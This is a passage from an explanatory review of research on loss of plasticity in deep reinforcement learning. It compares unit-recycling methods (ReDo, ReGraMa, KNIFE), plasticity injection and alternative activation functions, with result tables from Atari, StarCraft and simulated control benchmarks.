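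Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation on an 18-layer image classifier that received five new classes at a time, up to 100, and kept training on the old ones. With ordinary training, the classifier ended up 5 per cent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation eliminated that gap and left almost no dead units. In another experiment, a network learned 5,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. On the last task, continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a fully reset network needed about 125. Replacing a few units at a time preserved features that a full reset would have erased.

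They acknowledge that their utility measure is a heuristic, and other versions exist. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) replaces |hᵢ| with how much a unit's output varies across a batch. A tanh unit stuck near 1 on every input has a high dormancy score and may have high utility under the original formula, but its output barely varies, so this version would mark it for replacement.

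### Scoring units by their gradients

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* gives three reasons why activations are harder to interpret in newer agents. Residual networks add the output of one branch to that of another, and you can't tell from the combined activation what each unit contributed. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, so a unit's activation depends on the other units in the layer. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero doesn't mean the unit has stopped learning.

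The paper proposes a score called GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but replaces the unit's average output with the average size of its gradient:

Gᵢ = (average gradient size for unit i) / (mean of that quantity over the layer)

ReGraMa is the matching version of ReDo. It recycles units with a score at or below a threshold, usually 0.01, every 1,000 steps.

A dead ReLU unit has a dormancy score of zero, but its gradient score is guaranteed to be zero only if the gradient is measured at the unit's input z. The paper's proof that a zero dormancy score implies a zero gradient score uses this gradient. The published formula instead uses the gradient at the unit's output h, which can be large because the loss might fall a lot if the unit produced an output. *PRIME* also measures a gradient at the output, that of the network's predictions, to find what it calls silent units.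 By that measure, a unit that ReDo has just recycled is silent until its outgoing weights change.

In a plain ReLU classifier that kept receiving new classes, ReDo and ReGraMa improved accuracy by similar amounts. They differed more in BRO-net, the BRO agent's normalised residual network. The table gives their scores relative to the same agent without recycling, over three runs, along with scores for shrink and perturb, continual backpropagation, and ReBorn, a multi-agent method described below.

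| Method | Humanoid Stand | Humanoid Run | Dog Stand | Dog Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
| Continual backpropagation | 1.18 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 1.06 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.07 |
| Shrink and perturb | 1.05 ± 0.12 | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
| ReBorn | 1.13 ± 0.06 | 1.05 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.13 |
| ReDo | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |

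ReDo averaged 1.00 over the four tasks, so it brought no overall gain, while ReGraMa averaged 1.14. Three runs are too few to rank the methods that scored between them. In deeper versions of the network, ReGraMa still helped, but ReDo gave little benefit and sometimes lowered the score.

Units with small gradients seem to contribute little to the agent, so replacing them is unlikely to discard something useful they have already learned. In a pruning test on Dog Walk, removing the low-gradient units that ReGraMa selected reduced the agent's performance only slightly, and less than removing those that ReDo selected. The researchers also followed 1,000 units with low gradient scores, and none later rose above the threshold. By this measure, units can permanently lose the ability to learn, even in a network where the dormancy score is unreliable.

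The results were less clear when the researchers replaced SAC's ReLU units with tanh units. ReGraMa outscored ReDo on Ant, but the share of inactive units, as measured by gradients, kept rising during training.

### Stagnant units in multi-agent learning

In cooperative multi-agent learning, several agents share a reward. Value factorisation methods give each agent its own value estimate and use a mixing network to combine these into a team value. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*, Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that dormant units accumulate in the mixing network and tend to appear alongside over-active units, which have very large activations. Their method, ReBorn, treats both by transferring weights from over-active units to dormant ones. Qin and colleagues report that it improved several popular value factorisation methods.

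Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, argue that dormancy is the wrong thing to look for. They divide the length of each unit's gradient by the length of its incoming weights:

activity = ‖gradient‖ / ‖incoming weights‖

They average this over time and divide by the layer mean. A unit is stagnant if the result is below 0.25 and volatile if it is above 3. Suppose two units both have gradients of length 0.01, but their weights have lengths of 1 and 10. GraMa would give them the same score. The new score for the unit with larger weights is a tenth of the other's, because the same step changes its weights proportionally less.

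This is roughly each unit's effective learning rate, and it connects inactive units with growing weights, a rival explanation. It is only approximate because an optimiser such as Adam rescales gradients, so a unit with a small gradient can still take steps of normal size.

In a StarCraft battle game, the share of stagnant units in the mixing network of QMIX, a standard value factorisation method, rose from 13 per cent after 500,000 steps to 45 per cent after 3 million. To test directly whether stagnation does harm, Liu and colleagues used a simple game with two agents and blocked the gradients of chosen units in the mixing network, without changing how those units responded to inputs. The more units they blocked, the less accurately the network learned the rewards. This shows that units that stop learning can slow an agent's learning even while they remain active. But blocking gradients completely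 is more severe than natural stagnation, in which units still learn a little.

Their remedy, KNIFE, replaces each stagnant or volatile unit with three units that receive the same inputs:

- a frozen copy of the old unit, which preserves what it had learned
- a new unit with random weights, which is free to learn
- a frozen copy of the new unit with its outgoing weights reversed in sign, which cancels the new unit's initial output

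At first, the three outputs add up to the old unit's output, so the predictions don't change even if the old unit was highly active. Unlike in ReDo, the new unit's outgoing weights are not zero, so its incoming weights can get a gradient from the first step. KNIFE then shrinks the frozen weights by 0.5 per cent per training step and removes them once they are negligible. At that rate, a weight of 1 falls below 0.0001 after about 1,840 steps, so the old knowledge has to pass to trainable units fairly quickly.

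Liu and colleagues then swapped the selection criteria between methods. This is a more useful comparison than a contest between complete algorithms, because it separates the choice of units from the way of replacing them. They trained QMIX over five runs on standard battles and on a version that alternated between two types of fighter every 500,000 steps. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Units replaced | Standard battles | Alternating battles |
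|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.0 ± 3.6 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| ReDo | Dormant | 50.3 ± 2.5 | 81.2 ± 1.4 |
| ReDo | Stagnant | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 88.0 ± 0.6 |
| KNIFE | Dormant | 55.4 ± 3.1 | 87.1 ± 2.3 |
| KNIFE | Stagnant and volatile | 60.9 ± 1.9 | 91.2 ± 1.2 |
| KNIFE | Not stagnant | 46.1 ± 2.1 | 77.5 ± 0.4 |

ReDo in its original form did no better than plain QMIX. Selecting stagnant units instead of dormant ones added 4 to 7 points, and using KNIFE instead of ReDo added 3 to 6 points, so how a method replaced units mattered about as much as which units it chose. ReBorn won 53 per cent of standard battles and 80 per cent of alternating ones, so it had no clear advantage over plain QMIX either. It did better with MADDPG, another multi-agent algorithm, raising the win rate from 20 to 29 per cent. KNIFE reached 35 per cent with MADDPG, and ReDo 10 per cent.

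The swaps support the claim that stagnation is a better criterion than dormancy for choosing which units to replace in these networks. This is weaker than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that stagnant units are the primary cause of lost plasticity. KNIFE still helped when it replaced dormant units, which would be surprising if only stagnation mattered.

### Fewer dormant units or more fresh ones

ReDo removes dormant units and adds fresh ones. In DQN, the pruning test partly separates these two effects. Removing dormant units did not change the agent's performance, but replacing them improved it. The dormant units were therefore not harmful themselves, and the benefit came from the new units.

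If a shortage of working units explained ReDo's success, widening the network should have helped much more than it did. Unlike the extra units in a wider network, recycled units are introduced during training, with random incoming weights and no history of fitting early data or outdated targets. In this respect ReDo is a small, repeated reset, so its success is as consistent with the primacy bias as with dormancy.

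The best threshold also complicates the dormancy explanation. DQN scored higher with τ = 0.1 than with 0 or 0.025, so some of the gain came from replacing units that still produced an output. Such units may be nearly useless in practice, but unlike dead units, they can still learn.

In a plain ReLU network, continual backpropagation and KNIFE may succeed partly because they replace the same units as ReDo. A dead ReLU unit has zero utility and gets no gradient, so all three methods would select it. This overlap makes the success of the other two methods weaker evidence against dormancy. It can't explain the results in BRO-net or QMIX, where ReDo brought an overall gain when it selected units by a gradient-based score but not when it selected them by dormancy.

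Dohare and colleagues found clearer evidence that plasticity can improve or decline without a matching change in the number of dead units. They trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another. L2 regularisation reduced the loss of plasticity even though the share of dead units kept rising. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, although the share of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank were all similar to those under ordinary training.

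Better scores after recycling therefore show that a trained agent can benefit from new units if it keeps what it has learned, and that replacing dormant units is a convenient way to introduce them. The scores don't establish that inactive units caused the plateau, though inactivity may contribute in DQN, where dead units are common and rarely recover. A more direct test would give an agent fresh parameters while leaving its dormant units in place.

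## Adding fresh parameters without changing the agent's predictions

When an agent improves after a reset, the cause may be its new weights or the different data it collects because its behaviour has changed. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) designed a test to separate these causes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*. Plasticity injection adds fresh parameters to a network without changing its predictions at that moment, and it leaves any dormant units in place. It improved an agent's scores in about half of 57 Atari games. Poor exploration alone can't easily explain this improvement, though some of it may come from the extra capacity.

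### How injection works

The method treats the network as two parts. The encoder φ consists of the first layers, which turn an image x into features, and the head h consists of the remaining layers, which turn the features into predictions. At the moment of injection, the agent freezes the head's weights θ, draws a new set of random weights and makes two copies of it, θ′₁ and θ′₂. Only the first copy trains. The network's prediction becomes

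h(φ(x); θ) + h(φ(x); θ′₁) − h(φ(x); θ′₂)

The two copies start out identical, so they cancel and the prediction stays the same. The number of trainable parameters also stays the same, because the new trainable head is the same size as the old one. The encoder keeps learning from gradients that reach it through all three heads. The target network gets the same additions.

Suppose the encoder produces a single feature of 2 for one state and action, and the old head predicts 50. Each new head has one ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so it outputs 0.4. The target is 53, so the prediction is 3 too low. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −3 × 1 = −3 for the outgoing weight and −3 × 0.4 × 2 = −2.4 for the incoming weight. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the outgoing weight to 0.7 and the incoming weight to 0.74. If the encoder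 stays fixed, the trained head then outputs 0.7 × 0.74 × 2 = 1.036.

| | Old head (frozen) | New head (trained) | Copy (frozen, subtracted) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before injection | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| At injection | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 |
| After one update | 50 | 1.036 | 0.4 | 50.636 |

Resetting the head would have cut the prediction from 50 to 0.4.

Injection makes a difference only if the head has a hidden layer. In a single linear layer, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by a feature, whatever the weight's current value. So under plain gradient descent, a fresh linear layer added this way would learn exactly what the old one would have learned.

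### Losing plasticity without exploring

Before testing agents, Nikishin and colleagues showed that a network can lose plasticity even when exploration plays no part. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up N Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected states and the returns that followed them. They then trained a single network to predict the returns for each policy in turn, for 1,000 iterations each.

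A network that kept its weights from one policy to the next took longer and longer to reduce its training error, while a freshly initialised network could fit every data set. Both were trained on the same data, so exploration can't explain the difference. Bootstrapping can't explain it either, because the targets were actual returns.

### Four Atari games

In their main study, Nikishin and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it. They trained the agent on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three runs per game. Its network had five layers, and the last two formed the head. Most experiments used a single injection after 50 million frames.

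To diagnose an agent that has stopped improving, they take a saved copy, inject it and compare its learning curve with that of the original. They illustrate the possible outcomes with four games, injecting after 25, 50 or 100 million frames:

| Game | Without injection | With injection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Score stalled | Final return doubled | Severe loss of plasticity |
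| Space Invaders | Kept improving | Improved faster late in training | Gradual loss of plasticity |
| Assault | Score stalled | Little change | Exploration problem |
| Robotank | Kept improving | Little change | No sign of lost plasticity |

In Assault, the agent stalled at a score of about 2,800 with or without injection, so Nikishin and colleagues looked for another cause. They found a video of a skilled player and saw that the game changes at about that score. Until then, enemies appear only above the player's ship, but afterwards they also come from the left and right. The agent had learned that shooting sideways was useless, and now had to rediscover those actions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by making the agent explore more.

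Varying the injection time helps show when the agent lost plasticity. In Phoenix, earlier injections led to earlier gains, which suggests that the agent had lost plasticity by about 25 million frames, and possibly sooner, since no earlier injection was tested. In Space Invaders, all three injection times gave similar results, which suggests that the loss had little effect until around 100 million frames.

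The Space Invaders result is hard to explain if a network simply loses plasticity the longer it trains. A head added at 25 million frames had trained for 175 million by the end, almost as long as the original head in an ordinary run, yet it was still learning faster. Something in the first 25 million frames may have harmed the original head, as the primacy bias would predict, or the larger network may have helped.

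### How many games benefit

Nikishin and colleagues sorted the 57 games by looking at the learning curves. Injection brought a consistent improvement in 12 games and a minor one in 18. It made a negligible difference in 24, including Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and had a negative effect in three. To estimate the gain in each game, they used the best of the three injection times. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because the best of three noisy scores is partly due to luck.

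The harm from injection was slight in Assault and Robotank but clearer in DemonAttack, one of the main games in which Sokar and colleagues observed dormant units accumulating in DQN. Injection adds a fresh version of the first layer after the image-processing layers, where dormancy is usually worst. If a shortage of active units in that layer was the obstacle, DemonAttack should have been a promising case. The agents differed slightly and there were only three runs, but this result counts against the dormancy explanation, at least for the head.

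The benefit grew as Nikishin and colleagues raised the replay ratio or the learning rate, and shrank as they made the network larger. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs, reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that practitioners can limit plasticity loss by lowering the replay ratio or learning rate, using a larger network, or adding normalisation.

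Higher replay ratios and learning rates also produce more dormant units, so those two results fit the dormancy explanation. The effect of network size fits less well, because Sokar and colleagues found that widening DQN left the percentage of dormant units about the same, whereas here a larger network gained less from injection.

### Fresh weights or a larger network

Injection keeps the number of trainable parameters constant but increases the total number, and the frozen parameters still contribute to the predictions. The new head has to learn only a correction to the old predictions, whereas a freshly initialised network of the original size would have to learn everything. An agent might therefore improve after injection even if it had not lost plasticity as defined here, because its network had always been too small.

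Nikishin and colleagues also trained a wider network from the start, with as many parameters as the encoder, the old head and the trained new head combined. It scored about as well as the agent with injection. Further injections at 100 and 150 million frames didn't help networks of the standard size but did help smaller ones. Nikishin and colleagues attribute both results to larger networks keeping their plasticity for longer, but a shortage of capacity would also explain them.

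Another experiment doubled the width of the head's hidden layer at 50 million frames and kept the old weights. This brought no significant gain, which is some evidence against the capacity explanation. But the added weights also changed the agent's predictions, which may have cancelled any benefit.

Injection takes less computation than using a large network throughout, because the agent trains the small one for the first 50 million frames. This saved about 20 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Injection still needs more memory and training time than an ordinary small network.

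Plasticity injection raised the aggregate score across the 57 Atari games by about 20 per cent compared with other methods that can be applied partway through training. These were resetting the last one or two layers, shrink and perturb, and widening the network. None of these alternatives differed significantly from plain Double DQN.

The conditions favoured injection, however. After a reset, the agent had to recover using a replay buffer that held only 4 million frames, or 8 per cent of what it had seen by the 50-million mark. The best settings for shrink and perturb used no shrinking and only a little noise, so they left the network nearly unchanged.

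### What the new weights change

Changes to the optimiser explain little of the benefit. Nikishin and colleagues found only a marginal effect when they reset the optimiser's running averages without adding a new head. Injection still worked when they copied the old head's averages to the new one.

Weight growth is another possible cause of lost plasticity. In one version of the method, the agent injected a new head only once the overall size of its weights had more than tripled. This worked as well on aggregate as injecting at 50 million frames. Enduro reached the threshold after about 20 million frames, while Robotank did not reach it in 200 million, which is consistent with Robotank showing no sign of lost plasticity. Yet L2 regularisation, which limits weight growth, left the aggregate score about the same at the best of six strengths and lowered it at higher ones. Weight growth may therefore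 be a useful warning sign without being the cause.

Like a reset, injection changes too many things at once to show which kind of damage stopped the agent improving. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not identify the cause, and describe lost plasticity as their best interpretation of the gains. A probe task, such as the one Bordne and Biedenkapp use, measures more directly how well a network can fit new targets. Injection tests the more practical question of whether fresh parameters would raise the agent's score.

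### Why injection may not help a damaged network

The test can also miss a damaged network. If a critic has diverged and predicts 5,000 where no return can exceed 100, injection preserves that prediction. The new head must first learn to lower it by at least 4,900, whereas a reset would remove the error at once.

Injection also leaves the encoder's weights as they are, so it can't repair damage there. Nikishin and colleagues tried adding a new encoder and head, but this version had the lowest aggregate score of those they compared, presumably because the new encoder had to learn its features from scratch.

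Ma and colleagues tested the parts of DrQ-v2 separately. They replaced the encoder with a frozen one pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Data augmentation still helped greatly, so its benefit could not have come from preserving the encoder's plasticity. They then applied injection to the actor and the critic separately on Walker Run. Neither injection changed performance when the agent had used augmentation throughout. From the runs without early augmentation, they concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main problem, though injection can't explain what caused that loss.

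More recent results have been less favourable to injection. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) compared it with several kinds of reinitialisation, including their own method, which makes each layer's weights nearly orthogonal while keeping them close to their old values. They trained DQN on Asterix, BeamRider and DemonAttack for 2.5 million steps at a replay ratio of 1, with five runs each, and intervened once at the midpoint. All methods started from the same saved agent and replay buffer, so luck earlier in training could not favour any of them. Injection did poorly, shrink and perturb brought a slight improvement, and a full reset did better still.

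The full reset's success suggests that the old weights were limiting the agent and that injection did not fix the problem. The damage may have been in the encoder, which a full reset replaces. Resets had an advantage they lacked in the earlier study, because the buffer held 1 million transitions, about 80 per cent of the agent's experience at the midpoint. A full reset also changes the agent's behaviour, so better exploration may explain part of its lead.

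Han and colleagues also found that injection did poorly with SAC on three simulated humanoid tasks. In those tests they applied injection to the whole critic, much like the version that had done worst on Atari, so the result is less informative about injecting only a head.

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, studied environments that change gradually. In one set of tasks, the mass of a simulated body drifted up and down. DQN and TD3 agents with an injection halfway through training did worse than agents that protected what they had learned by restricting or slowing changes to their weights. Chua and colleagues conclude that instability was a bigger problem than a lack of plasticity, though they acknowledge that they did not measure plasticity directly.

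Their experiment is a weak test of injection. They changed only the last layer and describe the procedure as giving it new random weights. If they preserved the predictions and the layer was linear, the change should have had almost no effect. If they did not preserve the predictions, it was an ordinary reset. Either way, the agent got no fresh hidden units. Yuan and colleagues also describe Plasticine's version of injection as replacing a network's final layer, so other studies that use it may have the same weakness.

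In multi-agent learning, Liu and colleagues found that QMIX won more StarCraft battles with KNIFE than with injection. Injection adds whole layers once, whereas KNIFE applies the same idea to individual units and repeats it every 200,000 steps. Liu and colleagues argue that injection's new head may start with dead units, so they give KNIFE's new units a positive bias. Dead units at the start seem unlikely to explain much of the difference, because ordinary networks start with similar random weights and learn well.

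The two methods differ more clearly in how much they depend on preserving predictions. KNIFE did worse without the frozen units that keep the network's output constant. Injection performed about the same in most Atari games without the subtracted copy of the new head, although its gain in Yars' Revenge was smaller. KNIFE would probably cause more disruption than injection if nothing cancelled the new units' output, because it scales its new outgoing weights to match the existing network and intervenes repeatedly.

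The strongest results for injection still come from Double DQN, a 2016 agent with a small network and no normalisation by default. Nikishin and colleagues did not test residual networks or transformers, and the gains have not carried over to PPO.

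## Changing the activation function

An activation function turns a unit's weighted sum, z, into its output. A ReLU unit dies if z is negative on all the data. If dead units cause agents to stop improving, an agent whose units can't die should keep improving. If that agent also stops improving, dead units are not a necessary cause.

A success would prove less, because a new activation function changes more than the number of dead units. It can also change the size of a layer's outputs, the functions the network can easily represent, and the number of weights.

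### Functions that keep a gradient

The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to the slope of its activation function at z. The table compares several functions for negative z.

| Function | Output for negative z | Slope for negative z | Slope at z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | αz | α, often 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ELU | e<sup>z</sup> − 1 | e<sup>z</sup> | 0.05 |
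| PELU | a(e<sup>z/b</sup> − 1), with a and b learned | (a/b)e<sup>z/b</sup> | 0.05 if a = b = 1 |
| Concatenated ReLU | 0 and −z | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| Sine-cosine pair | sin z and cos z | cos z and −sin z | −0.99 and 0.14 |

For positive z, leaky ReLU and ELU output z unchanged, as ReLU does, while PELU multiplies it by a third learned number. ELU's slope is never exactly zero, but at z = −10 it is only about 0.00005, so a unit at that value is effectively dead. Leaky ReLU's slope is the same for all negative z.

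Concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, gives each pre-activation z two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z). If z is −3, for example, the outputs are 0 and 3. Both are zero only when z is zero, which almost never happens.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado, 2024) proposes using sine-cosine pairs in every layer. For any z, the squares of the slopes of sin(z) and cos(z) add up to 1, so at least one slope has a size of about 0.71 or more.

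### Leaky ReLU in DQN

Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU in DQN with leaky ReLU, using a slope of 0.01, and trained the agent at a replay ratio of 1. The network had only slightly fewer dormant units than with ReLU, and the agent's performance still dropped during training. ReDo prevented the drop with both activation functions.

DQN can therefore deteriorate when none of its units is strictly dead. The result is less informative about nearly inactive units. Sokar and colleagues used a dormancy threshold of τ = 0.1 in this test. A leaky unit with z = −5 on every state outputs −0.05, so it counts as dormant in a layer with a mean absolute output of 1. It still gets a gradient, but one that is a hundredth of what it would be for positive z. Adam normally scales small gradients up, but the large ε in these experiments limits this, so such units may have learned too slowly to be useful.

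### An agent that cycles through Atari games

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied a more severe kind of change by training a Rainbow agent on five Atari games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, and then repeating the cycle. They never reset the weights or emptied the replay buffer between games. Some of their experiments lasted 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

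Each time the agent returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually finished with a worse policy. In some games it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because an agent that had only forgotten a game could relearn it as well as it did the first time. Abbas and colleagues saw similar declines with ten games, with shorter and longer visits, and with DQN.

Smaller changes did not always cause a loss of plasticity. When the agent cycled through variants of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway, and in Space Invaders its performance fell in only one variant.

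To see what had gone wrong, Abbas and colleagues examined the network halfway through each visit to Alien. By the tenth visit, its weights were changing only 20 per cent as much as on the first. In an agent that had played only Alien for the same number of frames, the weights were still changing 75 per cent as much. The cycling agent's loss had grown, so it had plenty left to learn. A large loss would normally produce large gradients, but the gradients had almost vanished.

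This is because Rainbow's network splits into two branches after the image-processing layers, each with a hidden layer of 512 units, and fewer than 1 per cent of the units in these hidden layers had a non-zero output. The image-processing layers stayed active, but they learn from gradients that pass through the branches, so little gradient reached them.

This figure is an average over states, so it doesn't mean that 99 per cent of the units were dead. If every unit were active on one state in a hundred, the average would be the same. But the number of non-zero gradients in batches of 32 states also fell sharply, which suggests that many units were inactive on whole batches.

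With CReLU, Rainbow matched or improved on its earlier performance each time it returned to any of the five games. About half of the outputs stayed non-zero, as the function guarantees, and the gradients no longer collapsed. Its weights kept changing, even more than those of the agent that had played only Alien.

CReLU also doubles the number of outputs, so the benefit could have come from a wider network. Abbas and colleagues controlled for this by testing two versions:

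| Version | Weighted sums in a 512-unit layer | Outputs | Weights compared with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of inputs to the function | 512 | 1,024 | Doubled in every layer except the first |
| Same number of outputs | 256 | 512 | Halved in every layer except the last |

The smaller version scored lower than the larger one but also kept its plasticity. The extra width therefore improved the scores, but it can't explain why the agent could still learn.

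Rainbow did about equally well with ReLU and CReLU when it learned a single game from scratch for 100 million frames, so CReLU isn't simply a better function in general. This makes the results with cycling games stronger evidence that inactive units contribute to the loss of plasticity. But it also suggests that inactive units did not limit Rainbow's performance in ordinary training on one game.

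CReLU did not prevent forgetting. The agent had to relearn each game on every visit, and in most games it fell further and further behind an agent trained on that game without interruption. CReLU's benefit has also not carried over to PPO.

### Rational functions

Another approach is to let the network learn the shape of its activation function. Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) used a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another:

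R(z) = (a₀ + a₁z + … + a₅z⁵) / (1 + |b₁z + … + b₄z⁴|)

The network learns the ten coefficients along with its weights. The absolute value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. If P is the numerator and D the denominator, the slope is (P′D − PD′)/D², where P′ and D′ are their slopes. For negative z, the slope can be positive or negative, and it is zero over a whole range only if P′D and PD′ are equal throughout that range. Training starts with coefficients that approximate leaky ReLU.

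Delfosse and colleagues tested these functions in DQN on 15 Atari games, with five runs each. One version learned a separate function for each layer, and another shared a single function across the network. In the table, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

| Game | Leaky ReLU | Leaky ReLU, Double DQN | PELU | Rational | Shared rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2 | 49 | 26 | 242 | 168 |
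| Breakout | 558 | 286 | 788 | 1,134 | 1,210 |
| Enduro | 16 | 48 | 25 | 141 | 129 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Space Invaders | 34 | 31 | 50 | 42 | 95 |
| Time Pilot | 15 | 7 | 124 | 341 | 253 |
| Games above human level | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

In every game, one of the two rational versions had the best average score. Their success is hard to attribute to a lack of dead units, because the baseline used leaky ReLU, whose units can't die either. Yet the baseline's scores fell during training on Jamesbond, Time Pilot and Seaquest.

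The baseline was also unusually weak. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the original DQN's optimiser with Adam but kept its learning rate of 0.00025. That is four times the rate Sokar and colleagues used with Adam, and high learning rates are known to damage these networks. Rational functions may have helped partly by making DQN less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate.

They also reduced overestimation, which Delfosse and colleagues measured as

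(predicted value − actual return) / actual return

An agent that predicts a return of 150 and obtains 100 has an overestimation of 0.5, or half the return it obtained. Rational activation functions reduced overestimation at least as much as Double DQN did. In several games, Double DQN only delayed the drop in performance, so Delfosse and colleagues doubt that overestimation fully explains the drop.

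One experiment tested whether the function's shape or its ability to adapt was responsible for the improvement. The functions that trained agents had learned were frozen and used in new agents. These agents did better than agents with leaky ReLU, so the shape helped. Letting the functions keep adapting helped further mainly in games whose images change during play. In games that change little, the frozen functions sometimes did better.

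Much of the gain in Atari could come from rational functions making the network more expressive, rather than from preserving plasticity. Rational functions also raised a small network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.0 to 84.3 per cent in ordinary image classification, where the data never change.

### Products of tanh units

Tanh units can't die by outputting zero for every input, but they can get stuck near 1 or −1. In *Hadamard Representation*, Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared tanh with ReLU in the last hidden layer of DQN on eight Atari games. They counted a unit as dormant if its output barely varied between states. About 40 per cent of the tanh units became dormant, compared with about 60 per cent of the ReLU units, and the tanh layer had a higher effective rank. DQN still scored worse with tanh.

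Kooi and colleagues argue that a stuck tanh unit does more harm than a dead ReLU unit. A dead unit contributes nothing to the next layer, while a stuck one adds a constant equal to plus or minus its outgoing weight. On Seaquest, these constants grew until they contributed about as much to the predicted values as the active units did. But they may not have done any harm, since the next layer can cancel a constant by adjusting its bias, and predicted values often need a large constant anyway.

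To make units less likely to get stuck, Kooi and colleagues compute two weighted sums of the same inputs, u and v, and multiply the results:

h = tanh(u) · tanh(v)

The unit's output is tanh u · tanh v, so its slope with respect to u is (1 − tanh²u) · tanh v. At u = 3 this slope is almost zero, but the output is 0.995 · tanh v, which still responds to v. The unit therefore gets stuck only if both factors saturate. With ReLU, multiplying two factors makes a unit more likely to get stuck, because the product is zero if either factor is zero.

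If each factor is dormant with probability p, independently of the other, the product is dormant with probability p² for tanh and 2p − p² for ReLU:

| Function | Dormant without products | Predicted with products | Measured with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 39% | 15% | 30% |
| ReLU | 62% | 86% | 73% |

Both changes were in the predicted direction but less than half as large as predicted. Kooi and colleagues describe the match as close, but they compare a predicted change in percentage points with a measured relative change. The two factors probably tend to get stuck at the same time, so the independence assumption fails.

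The products raised DQN's normalised score from 0.91 to 1.03. Widening the layer to add the same number of weights lowered the score to 0.49, so added capacity does not explain the gain. The method also beat CReLU and ReDo on 51 Atari games with PQN, a relative of DQN that learns from many copies of a game in parallel.

Kooi and colleagues then tried products in two strong recent agents, SimbaV2 and MR.Q. SimbaV2's score on simulated humanoid tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.84, and MR.Q's on difficult image-based control tasks rose from 1.00 to 1.17. Effective rank rose in both agents. Both have almost no dormant units, so preventing dormancy can't explain these gains. Kooi and colleagues attribute them to the richer combinations of features that multiplication allows, which may also account for part of the improvement in DQN.

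### Steeper slopes and current practice

The slope of 0.01 in the DQN test may have been far too small. In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) compared many functions on image classifiers that learned a series of tasks, and found that leaky functions worked best with slopes between 0.6 and 0.9. The table gives average accuracy during training, in per cent, for two of their five benchmarks. In the first, the network must memorise new random labels for handwritten digits, and in the second it must tell new pairs of image classes apart.

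| Function | Random labels | Pairs of classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 20.0 | 73.7 |
| tanh | 63.4 | 71.0 |
| ELU | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| CReLU | 89.5 | 84.9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 91.5 | 85.3 |
| Rational | 92.4 | 80.7 |
| Sine-cosine pairs | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Randomised smooth leaky ReLU | 93.3 | 86.2 |

The last function is their own. It rounds off the corner of leaky ReLU at zero and varies the slope at random during training.

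With slopes close to zero, about 45 per cent of the units were inactive, and networks with more inactive units were less accurate. The correlation was −0.51, so inactivity accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. As the slope approached 1, accuracy fell again even though few units were inactive. Lillo and Cheney attribute this second decline to unstable optimisation.

The ranking was different for agents. They trained PPO on a repeating sequence of simulated bodies and scored its performance in the last cycle from 0 to 1. Their own function came first with 0.39, but the sigmoid function came second with 0.33. Sigmoid units saturate at both ends, as tanh units do. In classifiers with either function, saturation had not subsided in about half of the runs after the scale of the units' inputs suddenly changed. Each function had five runs, and the margins of error for second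 place and below overlap.

Despite these results, ReLU and tanh are still the most common choices in deep reinforcement learning, according to Lillo and Cheney. Strong agents such as SimbaV2 and MR.Q avoid dormant units mainly through layer normalisation. Normalisation can even make ReLU suitable for networks that multiply the outputs of layers together. In *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet did this with ReLU or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) layers in a normalised PQN agent. The agent performed well and had very few dead units.

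### Losing plasticity without dead units

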